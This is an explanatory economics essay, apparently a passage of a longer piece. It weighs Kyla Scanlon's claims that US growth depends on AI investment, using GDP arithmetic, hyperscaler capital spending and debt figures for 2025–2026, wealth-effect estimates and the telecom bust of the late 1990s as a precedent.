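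AI investment accounted for only part of the growth. In the first estimate for that quarter, information processing equipment grew 37.4 percent and software 9.6 percent. If each made up 2 percent of GDP, an even split of Furman's 4 percent, they contributed about 0.9 point before imports, a little over a quarter of the 3.4 percent. Both have probably grown as a share of GDP since Furman's figure, so their contribution may be closer to a third. Consumer spending contributed around 2.6 points. Hamilton notes that the big change from the previous quarter came from inventories, goods that companies had produced but not yet sold.

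Investment outside AI also seems to have recovered. Business investment is about 14 percent of GDP, so its 12.7 percent growth in the first estimate added about 1.8 points to GDP growth. Information processing equipment and software accounted for 0.9 to 1.2 points of that, and research and development for another 0.2, leaving about half a point. Bivens puts data center construction at 0.1 percent of GDP, which is too small to explain much of the remainder. These are rough shares from 2025, but they make it unlikely that investment outside AI as a whole was still shrinking.

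Scanlon's first premise therefore holds best for the first half of 2025, especially before subtracting imports. Her December essay includes a Barclays estimate that AI-related investment accounted for more than half of growth in 2025. BEA put that growth at 2.1 percent before the September 2026 update, so AI-related investment would have had to contribute more than 1 percentage point. Furman's method could produce a contribution that large, but it is hard to reach after subtracting imports, and harder still after allowing for what other industries would have done otherwise. By the third quarter of 2026, AI was one of several large contributors to growth.

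Her second premise was right about investment and housing in 2025, but has since become less accurate about consumers and business investment. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent in the first, and at least as fast in the third. That strength may not last. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an Atlanta Fed GDPNow estimate that growth will slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

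## What concentration means for fragility

Scanlon's October 8, 2025 essay, *AI Is the Market, and the Market Is the Government*, argues that the Trump administration had also come to depend on AI share prices. Rosano (2025), in *Journal*, quotes the line that AI "is both the economy and the stock market - and the government". A reader who posts as halalmoney quotes Scanlon's description of a feedback loop, in which rising share prices keep the public confident and that confidence gives the administration power. Investors then demand less compensation for political risk, which pushes share prices up again. The administration also protects the AI industry.

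Such a loop would also make a fall worse. The doubtful link is public confidence, because Scanlon's other essays describe young people who felt shut out while share prices set records. The loop more plausibly describes investors and officials. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government loan guarantee might be necessary to fund the company's investments. INET took this as a coded claim that OpenAI was too big to fail.

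Scanlon also points out that gold and AI shares were rising together, and she attributes gold's rise to fear of the system and that of AI shares to faith in a story. But gold also rises when central banks buy it or investors expect lower interest rates, so its price is weak evidence of whether AI shares are about to fall.

### The capital cycle

In February 2026 Scanlon gave a more ordinary economic reason to worry, the capital cycle. The prospect of high profits attracts investment, many companies' new capacity arrives at about the same time, and returns fall. Lenders then become cautious and companies stop building. Scanlon calls this last step a "capex retrenchment shock" and stresses that it can happen even if AI works.

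Scanlon's claim is weaker than the economist Servaas Storm's. Storm (2025) argues that $5 trillion of planned data center investment will not pay off because the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money "must fail". Scanlon's argument requires only that revenue arrive too late, or be too small, for what companies have spent.

Her evidence is an analysis by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin. OpenAI was projecting revenue growth of 108 percent a year for five years, and Oracle's cloud business 75 percent. At those rates, revenue after five years would be 39 times and 16 times its starting level. In the past 75 years, no company of comparable starting size had grown that fast for five years. This is a good reason to doubt the projections, but a company can miss them and still do very well. At 60 percent a year, its revenue would grow tenfold in five years. The danger is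 that suppliers and lenders have committed money on the assumption that OpenAI's revenue will grow 39-fold.

Scanlon's precedents of telecom, shale and Chinese property developers had very different consequences. US shale drillers cut investment sharply after oil prices fell in 2014, and the national economy slowed but kept growing. Chinese developers had borrowed heavily and taken buyers' money for unfinished apartments, so their collapse hurt households, lenders and local governments for years. How far the effects of a spending cut spread depends on who else relied on the spending, the share prices and the debt.

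### Lost orders

Suppliers would notice first. Hyperscalers would order fewer servers, and builders would finish their current sites without starting new ones. The four companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, roughly 2.3 percent of a GDP of around $32 trillion. If they cut a quarter of that within a year, and all the cuts were in the US, investment would fall by about $180 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP.

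Canceling the spending would reduce US output by less than the amount canceled, because some of the money would have gone to imports. The lost output would be about 0.4 percent of GDP if imports made up a third of the canceled spending, and 0.2 percent if they made up 60 percent. Imports would not protect construction workers, though, and data center construction was one of the few fields in which Scanlon still saw openings.

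### Falling share prices

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. Josh Bivens, in his briefing notes for EPI, thought it had done more to support the economy than AI capital spending.

His calculation starts from the price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with company profits. When he wrote, it was about 40 for the US market, higher than in 1929 and exceeded only around 2000. Suppose it fell to 30, a little above its average for 1989 to 2019, while profits stayed the same. Shares would lose a quarter of their value. Households own about $40 trillion of them, and the standard estimate is that each dollar of lost stock market wealth reduces consumption by about 2 cents:

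$$\$40\text{ trillion} \times 0.25 \times 0.02 = \$200\text{ billion} \approx 0.65\%\text{ of GDP}$$

Bivens concludes that this probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Relative to the size of the economy, households would lose about half as much wealth as they did when the housing bubble burst and share prices fell. Housing wealth also affects spending two or three times as much per dollar as stock wealth. But if households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of lost wealth instead of 2, consumption would drop by almost 1 percent of GDP.

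Scanlon's figure of over 20 percent of the S&P 500 for Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia is an imperfect measure of exposure to AI. It leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and it includes Apple, which the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) notes in *Will data centers crash the economy?* was roughly sitting out the data center race. If companies with a combined weight of 20 percent lost half their value and nothing else moved, the index would fall 10 percent. For it to fall 25 percent, as in Bivens's scenario, the rest of the index would also have to drop by about 19 percent. That would be a crash of the whole market, though other AI companies would account for some of the drop in the rest of the index.

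In late October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, its worst day ever, erasing $500 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). At 2 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, a permanent loss of that size would reduce consumption by $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP, even if US households had owned every share. Microsoft's shares had risen about 4 percent in extended trading the evening before, after strong results. Investors were still distinguishing between AI companies, which makes concentration less dangerous than if all their shares rose and fell together.

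A collapse in expected profits would remove that distinction. In a later summary for EPI, Bivens writes that a deflating stock market would "almost certainly" pull down much of the capex too, because both depend on the same expectations. Rounding up generously, he estimates that capex and the wealth effect together were adding nearly 1 percentage point to growth. Without that support, an economy growing at 2.5 percent would slow to 1.5 percent. The fall in consumption would subtract another 0.65 point and the cut in capex 0.2 to 0.4 point, leaving growth of around half a percent.

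That economy would have stalled without quite shrinking, but this calculation is rough. It leaves out the cuts in spending by people who lose their jobs, which would make things worse, and the lower interest rates and electricity prices that would help other industries. The Federal Reserve could speed up the recovery by cutting rates, though inflation near 4 percent would make it more reluctant to do so.

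### Strained borrowers

When a company funded by shareholders fails, the damage can be limited to the shareholders' losses, but lenders who lose money may stop lending to other businesses or fail to pay their own debts.

Bivens uses this difference to explain why the 2001 stock market crash did not threaten the financial system and the 2008 crisis did. Internet companies had mostly raised money by issuing shares. Home buyers had borrowed against their homes, so falling prices undermined the loans, and losses spread from one institution to another. In early 2026, he saw little economy-wide financial fragility in AI because companies were paying for most of the buildout from profits. But he warned that the financial sector is very good at hiding risks from the kind of data he was using.

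His point about profits is now out of date. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate minus capex, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

The companies have borrowed to fill the gap. The five largest hyperscalers issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. By Bloomberg's count, hyperscalers issued $108 billion in all of 2025 and nearly $220 billion in 2026 by mid-August.

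A broader Bloomberg count, which adds data center developers, reached almost $368 billion by late October. That was more than six times the total for the same period of 2025 and about a third of the increase in bond sales worldwide, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

Still broader measures include other AI-related borrowers and kinds of debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reports a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases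 that had not yet started and other obligations.

For a hyperscaler, negative free cash flow is partly a choice. If Amazon stopped building, its cloud and retail businesses would still bring in cash, and its free cash flow would recover quickly. Purchase commitments limit how fast a company can stop building, which would protect its suppliers for a while at its own expense.

Companies that borrow to build for the hyperscalers have no such escape, because their income comes from other companies' AI spending. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to companies such as Meta, has a credit rating below investment grade. Its bonds sold off sharply in October 2026 as investors worried about its growing debt, and 董 describes a chain reaction across the credit market. The cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default also jumped. The cost for Oracle had already more than doubled in the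 autumn of 2025, after it issued $18 billion in bonds and took out a $38 billion private loan, according to ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025).

The collateral is another weakness. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which the company assigns a useful life of six years. Unlike a house, which can recover its value after a crash, a server bought in 2026 will be near the end of its life in 2032 whatever happens to the market, so lenders who rely on such equipment need to be repaid quickly.

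None of this amounts to a crisis like the one in 2008. Investors had begun to demand higher yields for the risk, as much as 7.2 percent on some investment-grade data center bonds, and the largest borrowers have very profitable businesses. But Bivens's reassurance depended on the industry mostly funding its own spending, and in 2026 the industry needed to borrow.

### The telecom bust

In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, the economist Paul Krugman compares AI to telecom in the late 1990s, when companies overinvested in fiber-optic networks. He considers this overinvestment much more important than the overvalued websites people remember. The enthusiasm was justified, and nearly everything the advertisements promised came true. But the revenue came too slowly to prevent a collapse in telecom investment, which led to a recession and a long period of high unemployment.

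This is the best precedent for Scanlon's claim that a technology can succeed while its investors fail. It also makes Bivens's comparison of 2001 with 2008 less reassuring, because the economy went into recession even though the 2001 crash did not bring down the banks.

Smith writes that US telecom capex reached $120 billion in 2000, or about 1.2 percent of GDP, which was near the level of the data center boom in August 2025. The four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is almost twice that share of GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries. Bivens, by contrast, writes that the AI boom "kind of pales" beside the late 1990s, but he compares contributions to growth from a broad group of technology investments, and his data stop in mid-2025. In the late 1990s the wider economy was buying computers and software as well as fiber, so there was more spending to lose in the bust.

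Fiber also lasts for decades, so telecom companies with too much of it could stop buying for years. Servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so keeping the same capacity means replacing them. If Alphabet's 65 percent is typical, the hyperscalers will buy about $475 billion of servers and networking equipment in 2026, and replacing a sixth of it each year would cost roughly $80 billion. Earlier purchases need replacing too, so spending would not fall to zero, but it could fall a very long way.

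### Capital spending in 2026

No retrenchment had come by the autumn of 2026. In February, Axios put the four companies' combined plans for the year at about $650 billion, some $290 billion more than they had spent in 2025. They then raised them, as Fitzgerald's record of their guidance shows (in billions of dollars):

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
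| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | About 630–660 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's reduction came from other companies' delays in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Krugman had warned that companies might stop spending if they could not get enough electricity, and this delay at least shows that physical limits can slow a boom before customers lose interest.

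In the October 2025 essay, Scanlon described AI as "still searching for demand". A year later, Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had more than doubled, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was up 48 percent. That is strong evidence against a simple lack of demand, though some of the customers are AI companies spending their investors' money. Higher revenue also does not guarantee a profit. Alphabet's shares fell despite its cloud growth, as its search revenue grew 12 percent instead of the 15 percent analysts expected and investors feared that AI was taking business from search. If they are right, AI is reducing the income that Alphabet needs to pay for it.

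The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their guidance implies about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would be almost no increase. Fourth-quarter spending may be higher, because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's totals include finance leases. But if spending did level off, it would stop adding to GDP growth, even with no projects canceled.

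The companies promise further increases for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, slightly less than the $290 billion increase Axios reported for 2026. So even spending $1 trillion in 2027 might add no more to growth than the companies' original plans for 2026 would have.

### A slow deflation

In October 2026, Scanlon discussed these risks on a podcast from BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. She said the consensus was that the AI bubble would probably deflate slowly because so much money and so many participants were tied up in it (Soltys, 2026, *Kyla Scanlon on why AI dominates the stock market*). The consensus she described is milder than her own view a year earlier, when she considered a sudden fall in share prices "more likely".

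Not everyone shared this view. Two days before, Ma (2026) wrote in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that Wall Street was debating whether the latest warnings were real or another false alarm. In November, Minevich (2026) declared in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that the AI gold rush "as we knew it" was over.

Long contracts are a better reason to expect a slow decline than the large number of participants, which the housing bubble also had. In her February essay, Scanlon cited the economist Torsten Slok, who listed committed data center financing among the forces keeping the US out of recession. A company with years of purchase commitments cannot cut its spending overnight. But share prices can fall quickly, so the wealth effect could reduce consumer spending long before the last data center is finished.

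On the podcast, Scanlon called the connection between debt and data centers concerning and said it could go badly depending on how much companies borrow and from whom. The lender matters because a pension fund that holds a data center bond to maturity can absorb a loss without selling anything else, while a fund that bought the same bond with borrowed money may have to sell other assets immediately. Even the Federal Reserve's $680 billion measure leaves out one class of privately placed debt, and total bond issuance does not show how many buyers borrowed to pay for their bonds.
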